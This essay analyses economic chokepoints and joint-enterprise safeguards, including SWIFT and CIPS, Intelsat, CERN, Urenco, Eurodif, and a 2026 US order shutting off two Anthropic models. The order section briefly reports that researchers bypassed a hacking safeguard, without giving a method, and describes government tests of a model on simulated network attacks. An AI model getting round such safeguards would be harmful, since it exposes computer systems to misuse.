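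China's CIPS is larger than Russia's SPFS because foreign banks have a commercial reason to join, since it clears payments in yuan and China is a huge trading partner. Payment Expert (2026) says China built CIPS mainly to spread the use of the yuan, whereas Russia built SPFS out of fear of sanctions. CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg calculation in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026).

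At the end of June 2026, China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) had 210 direct participants and 1,619 indirect ones, according to 梁 (2026), in *Le système de paiement interbancaire transfrontalier en yuans couvre désormais 192 pays*. The distinction matters if banks are cut off from SWIFT. A direct participant has a CIPS account and can send instructions through the system's own messages. An indirect participant has to go through a direct one, and the two often communicate by SWIFT. According to Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, SWIFT messages accompanied an estimated 80 percent of CIPS payments in 2022.

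That share has probably fallen since. Steil notes that the number of direct participants grew from 139 to 193 after 2024, while the yuan's share of SWIFT payments declined and CIPS volumes rose. The yuan accounts for 3 to 4 percent of global payments in SWIFT data, but the governor of China's central bank puts its share at 6 to 7 percent when CIPS and transfers within banks are included (Ding 2026, *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*). But FXC Intelligence (2026) finds that CIPS still relies on SWIFT for a large proportion of its messages. It also counts only about 36,000 CIPS payments a day in the record month of March 2026, whereas SWIFT was already carrying about 45 million messages a day in 2022. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a payment may need several messages and SWIFT carries other kinds too, but SWIFT's is more than 1,000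 times larger.

If SWIFT excluded China's banks, CIPS could keep many yuan payments moving but would not replace the banks' dollar and euro business. It also cannot remove their fear of American penalties. Chinese banks refused Russian payments in 2024 even though they had a Chinese network available.

Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than a payment network because it costs more. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude that building it nationally is only partly feasible for all but a handful of states. Among other things, they suggest that neighboring countries pool their efforts, which would again make each country dependent on its partners.

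### Why leverage rises steeply near full control

A duplicate system can weaken a hub's owner even if it is much worse than the hub. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures a state's power over foreign firms by the profit they would lose if it cut them off. If a bank earns €100 million with access to the hub and €60 million without it, the state can demand concessions worth up to €40 million. If a duplicate lets the bank earn €85 million without the hub, the state can demand at most €15 million.

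The loss depends on how much of the foreign supply the coercing state controls and how easily buyers can switch. If the state controls a share s of that supply and withdraws it, the effective cost of buying from abroad is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (σ − 1))

σ is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers, and a low value means they are poor substitutes for one another. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods. The last column below shows results from their full formula, which also accounts for firms turning to domestic suppliers. These results are for a hypothetical country that spends 5 percent of its input costs on finance and buys a fifth of that finance abroad.

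| Share controlled | Cost of foreign finance multiplied by | Cost of foreign goods multiplied by | Profit lost from a financial cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.4 | 1.15 | 3.6 percent |
| 80 percent | 7.9 | 1.4 | 8.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 19 | 1.6 | 12.6 percent |
| 99 percent | About 370 | 2.5 | 26 percent |

Reducing control from 90 to 80 percent lowers the loss by about 4 percentage points, compared with only 1.2 points for a reduction from 60 to 50 percent. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's foreign financial services, which helps explain why they use financial sanctions so often. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing.

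They therefore argue that a rival supplying just 10 percent of the world's financial services would let a small or medium-sized country withstand much of this coercion. In the invented example, that rival would remove about a third of the loss. This is a large reduction for a small shift in spending, but the country would still be badly exposed. The estimates also use 2019 data for broad sectors, so they miss narrow chokepoints such as China's control of rare earths.

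### Why countries may insure themselves too much

Small alternatives are useful, but Clayton and colleagues show why it can be wasteful for every country to build one. In their model, governments first decide whether to subsidize a home system or restrict use of the dominant one. The state that controls the dominant system then makes its demands, and firms either comply or lose access.

Suppose ten countries use a payment system that an eleventh controls, and each gains €10 billion a year from it. While they rely on it, their own neglected systems are worth only €3 billion each. The controlling state can then demand concessions worth €7 billion from each country, leaving each with €3 billion. If a country forces its banks to use the home system, that system grows to be worth €6 billion. Each country is better off leaving than conceding, so all ten leave, but the total value falls from €100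 billion to €60 billion.

Each departure also makes the shared system less useful to the countries still in it, which can lead them to leave too. A government deciding whether to leave has little reason to consider that harm. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country leaves completely. They call this outcome extreme, and their more general version predicts only that countries tend to separate too much.

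### The economic security dilemma

States that fear coercion can also look for chokepoints of their own. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, Farrell (2026) presents an argument he made with Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. They argue that governments consider their own leverage and the leverage others have over them, but seldom consider what happens when many countries build up such power at once. Each country's attempt to protect itself threatens others, which respond in the same way, and all end up less safe. David Bulman and Matt Ferchen had each called this the "economic security dilemma", after the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on how defensive measures can alarm other states.

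Farrell's main example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. American pressure keeps those machines out of China. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which aims to stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling China older machines as well. China could respond by withholding rare earths, which would hurt Europe too, even though Europe did not choose the policy.

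The security-dilemma argument is persuasive where a measure both protects its owner and threatens others. China's rare-earth controls may deter American sanctions, but they can also halt production at a European factory. The argument is less persuasive for a system that only replaces lost access. Galileo protects Europe against the loss of GPS but gives it no way to turn off GPS for Americans. CIPS falls in between, because it protects China from exclusion and also lets it see other countries' yuan payments. The argument also assumes that each side mainly wants to be safe, and leaving a government unopposed will not calm it if it wants leverage to extract concessions.

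### Whether duplication reduces coercion

The opposing view is that duplicates make coercion less tempting because they make it less effective. Steil expects the move from SWIFT to CIPS to weaken the dollar as a sanctions tool. *Economic War Comes of Age* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes an article in which Edward Fishman recommends that the United States defend its vulnerabilities selectively and warns that overusing its leverage could erode American power. Clayton and colleagues likewise favor diversifying a few critical inputs, which would provide much of the security without breaking up most trade.

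GPS offers some support for this view. In 2007, while Europe was developing Galileo, the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal as the older ones had. Degrading it would have driven users toward Galileo. But American airlines and companies also depended on an accurate signal, so Galileo may have had little to do with the decision.

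Russia's duplicate systems have worked less well. Mir and SPFS reduced the damage at home in 2022, but they did not deter the EU or the United States from imposing sanctions. *Not a Single russian Bank Has Been Able to Regain Access* (2025), published by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, reports that Russian users' SWIFT traffic fell from 70 million messages in 2022 to 18 million in 2024. A duplicate that covers only domestic payments leaves foreign states with most of their leverage.

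The state that controls a hub can also discourage duplicates by limiting its own demands. In the example of the ten countries, if it promised never to take more than €3 billion from each, each would keep €7 billion by staying, more than the €6 billion it could get by leaving. The controlling state would collect €30 billion a year instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues use this result to explain why a dominant power might accept international rules that bind only itself. The promise works only if the other countries believe it when they decide whether to build, because they could not quickly build an alternative if the controlling state broke it.

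## Rules that limit one member's control of a joint enterprise

Other states are more likely to believe a dominant state's promise of restraint if that state cannot break it alone. Governments that set up joint enterprises have tried to ensure this with voting thresholds, legal immunity from the host state, a division of work that leaves no partner self-sufficient, and treaties on who may use a technology and who must receive its output.

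### Votes at Intelsat

When governments founded Intelsat, the satellite organization, in 1964, the United States could have built the system without the other members. According to Forethought, the United States had a large technological lead and the only rockets available to the members, and COMSAT, the American company that would manage the system, had already ordered the first satellite. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained over the rules.

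The treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), divided 100 votes among 19 countries. The United States had 61 (Forethought's figure is 60.1), the 15 European members had a total of 30.5, Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. A simple majority decided ordinary questions, so the United States could win those alone if enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the choice of satellite, needed a supermajority equal to the American vote plus 12.5, so the United States had to win support from other members.

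To pass a proposal, the United States needed at least 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes, so members holding more than 26.5 votes (27.4 by Forethought's figure) could block it. Europe could do so if it stayed united. But Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes together. With their support, the United States needed only four more, which Britain, France or Germany could each supply alone.

Europe's veto also had a time limit on the most important early decisions. If the members had not agreed within 60 days on the design, budget, contracts or launches of the early satellites, the requirement fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Europe could delay a decision by two months but not prevent it. Forethought notes that the United States had insisted on including these three countries as a counterweight to Europe.

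New members could weaken Europe further, because every founder's share shrank to make room for them. If newcomers took 10 percent of the votes, Europe would have 27.45 percent, and the newcomers together with Canada, Australia and Japan would have 17.65 percent. The United States could then get the 12.5 percent it needed without any European support. The treaty limited newcomers to 17 percent in total, which kept the American share just above half.

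In practice, the members decided most questions unanimously. This may be because the thresholds pushed the United States to compromise, or because the others saw little point in opposing the country that ran the system. COMSAT, which cast the American votes, also drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose most of the contractors.

The United States accepted a time limit on these advantages. In Forethought's account, it cared most about the early decisions and agreed to renegotiate later, by which time everyone expected its lead to have shrunk. The resulting treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in February 1973. No governor on the new board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much that governor's country used the satellites, and the other governors split any excess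 equally.

A major decision now needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it. To be sure of blocking a decision, it needed three allies, whereas under the 1964 rules it had needed none.

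The 1971 treaty also took management away from COMSAT, but gradually, because nobody else had run such a system. COMSAT kept a contract for six more years, but by the end of 1976 a director general who answered to the board was to take over all management and supervise COMSAT's work. Until then, Intelsat's secretary general could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but not take part.

These rules did not give the other members a way to launch satellites, so a member with enough votes to approve a satellite still depended on the country that could put it into orbit. In the early 1970s, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own launcher, Ariane.

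### Legal immunity and the host state

Intelsat had its headquarters in Washington, so American officials and courts could have interfered with it directly. The 1971 treaty therefore required the United States to sign a headquarters agreement, in which a host state gives up some of its authority over an international organization. Intelsat paid no income tax, and its officials were immune from legal proceedings over their official acts. SWIFT, an ordinary Belgian cooperative, has no such protection and must obey EU sanctions.

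CERN has had such an agreement with Switzerland since 1955, and has another with France because its site crosses the border. Police and other officials may not enter its premises without its consent. National courts generally cannot hear cases against it or order the seizure of its property.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which holds gold and currency for central banks, has even broader protection. Its 1930 charter forbids governments to confiscate or block its deposits in peace or war. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, the occupiers forced the Czechoslovak central bank to order the transfer of about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's Reichsbank. The Bank of England held the gold in London in the BIS's name. The BIS passed on the order, and the Bank of England carried it out. Britain was freezing Czechoslovak assets at the time, but its government's lawyers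 advised that the treaties on the BIS's immunity prevented Britain from stopping this transfer.

The immunity worked as intended, since the state holding the gold did not seize it. But it could not protect a depositor whose officials no longer controlled their own decisions, and it discouraged intervention by the one government that might have saved the gold.

A host state can also do a lot of damage without entering the building. CERN gets most of its electricity from the French grid. In 2022 it voluntarily shut down its accelerators two weeks early to save power during the energy crisis, but a hostile host could cut the supply. Hosts also control visas. In 1988, the United States refused to let the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat enter New York to address the United Nations, despite its headquarters agreement with the UN, and the General Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. A host can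 pressure an organization's suppliers and banks, which have no immunity, or end the headquarters agreement. Switzerland has a strong reason not to, because many other organizations in Geneva would take notice.

An organization with immunity from its host can still act against a member. In March 2022, the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to all BIS services and meetings, although the central bank remained a shareholder.

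### Divided functions on the International Space Station

Under a 1998 agreement, the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European partners each keep legal authority over the parts of the International Space Station they supplied, so the station has no single host state. The Russian and American sections also need each other to work. Drag from thin air gradually lowers the station's orbit, and Russian engines raise it again. American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way, but they regularly need help from Russian thrusters. American solar panels provide most of the power, including some for the Russian section.

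After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the partners in the International Space Station ended much of their other cooperation in space. Russia withdrew its launch staff from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana and stopped selling rocket engines to American companies, and the European Space Agency abandoned a joint mission to Mars. Dmitry Rogozin, then the head of Russia's space agency, asked who would keep the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. Russia nevertheless kept firing the engines that hold the station in orbit. In July 2022, Russia and the United States agreed to carry each other's astronauts. Rogozin's successor announced that month that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

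This is fairly good evidence that mutual dependence restrained both sides, because during the same war the same governments ended projects they could separate and kept the one they could not. It is not conclusive, because Russia might have stayed even if its section could have flown alone. Russia had no other station for its cosmonauts, and its planned replacement was years away.

The dependence has since become less equal. Only Russian spacecraft could carry crews to the station from 2011 until SpaceX began doing so in 2020, and NASA eventually paid up to about $90 million a seat. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022, and a SpaceX Dragon did so in November 2024. In June 2024, NASA hired SpaceX to build the craft that will bring the station down, a job earlier plans had given to Russian vehicles.

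These duplicates protect the United States from a Russian cutoff, but they also reduce its need to keep Russia as a partner. Divided functions can therefore restrain both sides only until one of them builds the missing part. Dividing functions also creates a risk that votes and immunities do not, because an accident or a shortage of money on one side can endanger everyone. The station, like CERN and ITER, did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

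### Urenco and control of a shared technology

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope that most nuclear reactors need, and enrichment raises that share. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5 percent, but the machines that produce it can also enrich uranium enough for a bomb. Partners in an enrichment plant therefore worry about both who gets the fuel and who learns to build the machines.

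Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands addressed both problems in the Treaty of Almelo, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). The treaty led to Urenco, which enriches uranium in centrifuges. Each country could take an equal interest. A joint committee, on which each of the three governments has one vote, makes all its decisions unanimously. The committee must approve exports of equipment or uranium, transfers of information outside the three countries, and the location of major plants. None of the three may use the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership.

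The treaty also guarantees supply. Urenco must make its best efforts to fill every order from customers in the three countries, even if that means building new capacity. If there isn't enough money, the customer's country can make up the shortfall. Suppose Dutch utilities place an order that requires a €100 million extension, and Urenco and the other two governments offer only €60 million. If the Netherlands provides the remaining €40 million, Urenco has to fill the order.

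Any member could leave on one year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years, but would remain bound by the rules on secrecy and peaceful use until the partners agreed on replacements. The treaty, like ITER's, has no procedure for expelling a member.

A government that thinks its partners have broken the treaty can ask for arbitration, but any other member can object on security grounds. This weakens the guarantee, because a refusal to supply nuclear material could easily raise such an objection. The location of the plants probably offers more protection. Urenco built plants at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in Britain and later Gronau in Germany, so a member that lost its partners would still have a plant on its own territory.

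A unanimity rule protects members from one another but also lets one of them delay the rest. In early 1978, the Dutch parliament demanded stricter safeguards before Urenco supplied fuel for two Brazilian reactors, according to the CIA's *Nuclear Fuel Safeguards* (1978). That March, a British member of Parliament asked whether Britain would use its own veto. According to Hansard (1978), the record of parliamentary debates, the energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that it had no need to because the conditions already negotiated with Brazil were adequate. The Dutch government's *Levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978) records that the Netherlands and Brazil exchanged notes on safeguards in September. Brazil, a customer with no seat on the committee, had to satisfy the Dutch parliament because its British and German suppliers could not overrule it.

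Urenco's owners later shared the technology more widely while keeping the designs secret. Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva each own half of the joint venture that now makes the centrifuges. A 2011 agreement let the two companies use the centrifuges in new American plants (reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology*, 2012). Only people with official approval may see the classified information, and the United States may pass the technology only to the European countries that signed the agreement.

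The "black-box" approach is to sell a machine without the knowledge needed to copy it. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) considers it a workable way to use sensitive technology without spreading the know-how. The approach also limits what a host state would gain by seizing centrifuges, because the host could run them but would have trouble replacing them when they failed.

Secrecy had already failed once, however, because the treaty bound three governments but did not stop one employee with access to centrifuge drawings. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors in the 1970s and took designs back to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran.

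### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran had tried a legal route to enriched uranium before it bought Khan's designs. In the 1970s it joined Eurodif, a consortium with France, Belgium, Italy and Spain that built an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that, unlike Urenco, Eurodif operated under French law alone, and only France had access to the technology. This made it hard for the other partners to misuse the technology, but it also left them without the information they needed to judge decisions about the plant.

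The ownership structure weakened Iran's position further. Iran held its stake in Eurodif through a holding company, Sofidif, of which it owned 40 percent and France owned 60 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that puts Sofidif's share of Eurodif at 25 percent and France's direct share at 28 percent. Iran's indirect stake was therefore 10 percent (40 percent of 25), and France's total stake was 43 percent. But France's majority in Sofidif presumably let it direct all of Sofidif's votes, which would give France 53 percent of the votes in Eurodif and leave Iran with none of its own.

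In 1974, the Shah's government lent $1 billion to France's Atomic Energy Commission to help build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini was not at first interested in nuclear power. Iran then demanded its loan back, while France argued that Iran owed money for the orders it had cancelled.

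The French companies sought payment in the courts of France, the host state. In *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (April 1982), they tried to freeze the repayments owed to Iran on a loan it had made to secure its supply. In 1984, France's highest civil court ruled that a foreign state's immunity does not always protect money tied to the commercial deal in dispute, so the companies could try to seize the repayments.

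France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in total for its loan and interest. American prices had risen to about 2.8 times their 1974 level by then, so Iran almost certainly got back less in real value than it had lent. Iran now wanted the uranium again and asked for delivery under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

In its *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005), circulated by the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA), Iran said it had bought a 10 percent share and provided $1 billion but had not received "even a gram" of uranium. It said it needed the uranium for a reactor that made medical isotopes. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed the shareholding but said the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran was entitled only to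 dividends, which France was blocking under UN sanctions.

Both accounts are selective. Iran's account omits that Iran cancelled the contract, just as the plant was opening. The medical argument is also doubtful, because Eurodif made low-enriched fuel for power stations, whereas by Iran's own account the research reactor first ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent. The French account relies on an agreement that Iran signed after 12 years of dispute, when it had little bargaining power left. Even if the contract had expired, France could have offered a new one to a shareholder that was asking to buy.

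Iran has used the episode to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. That argument has some force, but France's refusal in 1991 cannot have been the original reason for Iran's program, which began in the mid-1980s. The refusal may have strengthened the case for a duplicate that Iran was already building.

Eurodif supplied its other partners, so its structure alone does not explain Iran's treatment. The revolution, the cancelled contract and later the sanctions all mattered, and Urenco's treaty has never faced a comparable break between its members. But the structure left Iran without protection once relations failed, because Iran had no veto, no access to the technology, no plant at home and no treaty that obliged Eurodif to supply it. Areva closed the Tricastin plant permanently in 2012, according to *EURODIF's uranium enrichment plant ceases production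 permanently* (2012).

An enterprise can combine several of these tools, as Urenco does, because each addresses a different way of controlling it:

| Tool | Control through votes | Control through the host's law | Physical seizure | Refusal of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermajorities, vote caps and unanimity (Intelsat, Urenco) | Limited | Not limited | Not limited | Limited only if a refusal requires a vote |
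| Immunities and inviolable premises (CERN, BIS) | Not limited | Limited while the host honors the agreement | Forbidden, but not prevented | Not limited |
| Divided functions (International Space Station) | Not limited | Partly limited, since each partner governs its own section | Less useful, because the seized part needs the others | Deterred until one side has a substitute |
| Closed technology (Urenco) | Not limited | Not limited | Less useful, because the host cannot easily replace the machines | Not limited |
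| Supply guarantee (Urenco) | Not limited | Limited if the host respects the treaty | Not limited | Forbidden, but hard to enforce |

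## The US order of June 2026 that shut off two AI models worldwide

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest AI models. Anthropic shut both off for everyone, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. Foreign customers had no vote, treaty or supply guarantee to protect them. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI.

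### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a license to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time,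 according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | The public | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Order | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Partial exemption | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
| June 30 | Withdrawal of the order | No customers until the next day | The approved US institutions |
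| July 1 | Return of Fable 5 | The public | The approved US institutions, with talks on adding others |

Few customers can have come to depend on the two models, because they had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski note that some businesses still had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers who reached the models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. A similar order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

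### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

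Anthropic replied that the flaw exposed only minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be transparent and set out in law. The company later added a filter that it says stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

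Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But on June 26, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released a new model only to customers the government had approved (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Hostility to Anthropic may explain how harshly officials acted, but not why they soon wanted a say over OpenAI's customers as well.

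### From chips to weights to a running model

American export controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022, the United States tightened restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended controls to model weights through the AI Diffusion rule. The rule covered models with unpublished weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about as many as 100,000 chips perform in a month if each averages 400 trillion operations a second.

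The rule also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under arms embargoes could get almost nothing, and the rest faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. Allies in the middle group had complained about it, but it at least had a published threshold and a list of favored countries, both of which the June 2026 order lacked.

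Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually controls a product by publishing a rule, but this kind of letter lets it privately tell one company that certain exports require a license, starting immediately. The department had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

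Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer goes to France. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

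For foreigners inside the United States, the government could use the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. The rule fits an employee who handles the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether it fits someone who only asks the model questions, because the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

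The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a finished program's source code with enough work, but the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a conversation with a model a controlled release.

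Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible and suggests another basis for it. Export law defines technology broadly enough that it might cover a model's answer if the answer helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

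An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later. Doubts about the order's legality did little to help foreign users in the meantime, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a lawsuit usually takes far longer than the 18 days the order lasted.

### Foreign employees and allied governments

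The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States. Export law counts people as foreign unless they are American citizens or permanent residents, so a British researcher on a work visa in San Francisco was treated the same as a customer in London. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. CERN had been more lenient with Russian physicists, who could stay if an institute in another country employed them. A similar order would probably exclude many scientists at a joint AI project in the United States, unless the project's members had negotiated an exemption.

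US allies also lost access at first. Britain asked the White House for an exception and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026), which also lists NATO among the organizations that lost access. The exemption of June 26 covered only American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. For a few days, the French government therefore had no access to Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at an approved American company could use it.

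### What allies wanted and what they got

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, responded on June 15 that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). The timing was awkward for supporters of close ties with Washington, because the EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). Austria proposed that the EU consider hosting Anthropic in Europe (The News International, *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty*, 2026). A European office would not have solved the problem while the company, its weights and much of its staff remained subject to American law.

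At the G7 summit in Evian on June 17, President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). These partners could have been countries or individual companies. A government that relies on a list of approved companies has no assurance of access for its own agencies or for companies left off the list.

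In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that Europe had gained access, but this did not guarantee that access would continue. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski were still urging governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. The talks at Evian had evidently not settled the matter, since in October Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, still described the shutdown as increasing Europe's desire for its own AI.

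### National programs and open-weight models

Many governments had plans for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that foreign states cannot take away, before the order. The European Commission published its Tech Sovereignty Package on June 3, nine days earlier. The EU had also planned four or five shared "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. The order gave these plans more political support.

Most such programs still depend on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. They also cite the United Arab Emirates, which has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 but still relies on American chips. Britain expanded its public computing power about tenfold in a year, yet its main AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts. A single cluster for training a leading model draws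 25 to 35 times as much.

A country can match an existing model much more cheaply than it can keep up with new ones. Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion to train. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so another country could match that model a year later for about $350 million. But the cost of training the leading models has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. If that continued, the leading model a year later would cost $3.5 billion, ten times as much as matching the old one.

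Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative. Their developers publish the weights, and nobody can take back a copy that a government has stored. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the computers to run such models for essential public services would cost a country tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models, which the testers ran without some of their usual safeguards.

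This fallback has its own chokepoints. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3's developer also recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips. A government that wants protection from a cutoff therefore has to store the weights and own enough chips beforehand. Even then, its model would fall further behind newer models each year, whereas Galileo gives Europe a service comparable to GPS.

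### Whether the order was coercion

The United States used its legal authority over the supplier to deny access to a technology, which is the chokepoint effect. Coercion also requires a demand, and Washington asked nothing of foreign governments. It refused Britain an exception without offering one in return for anything, and American customers lost both models too. For allies, the order was closer to a badly designed security measure than to a threat, although Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that it was "inaugurating an era" of weaponizing American AI against traditional allies.

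The government made demands of Anthropic, and the company promised to give officials earlier access to new models, report misuse to them quickly and set aside compute for government testing. It had already been doing some of this. Lutnick cited these commitments when he eased and then lifted the restrictions. He also reserved the right to change the license requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

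Licensing could still become a way to coerce states. US officials had worried that Anthropic gave Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. With a list of approved customers, officials can see who uses the most capable models, and they could make approval depend on a country's dealings with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

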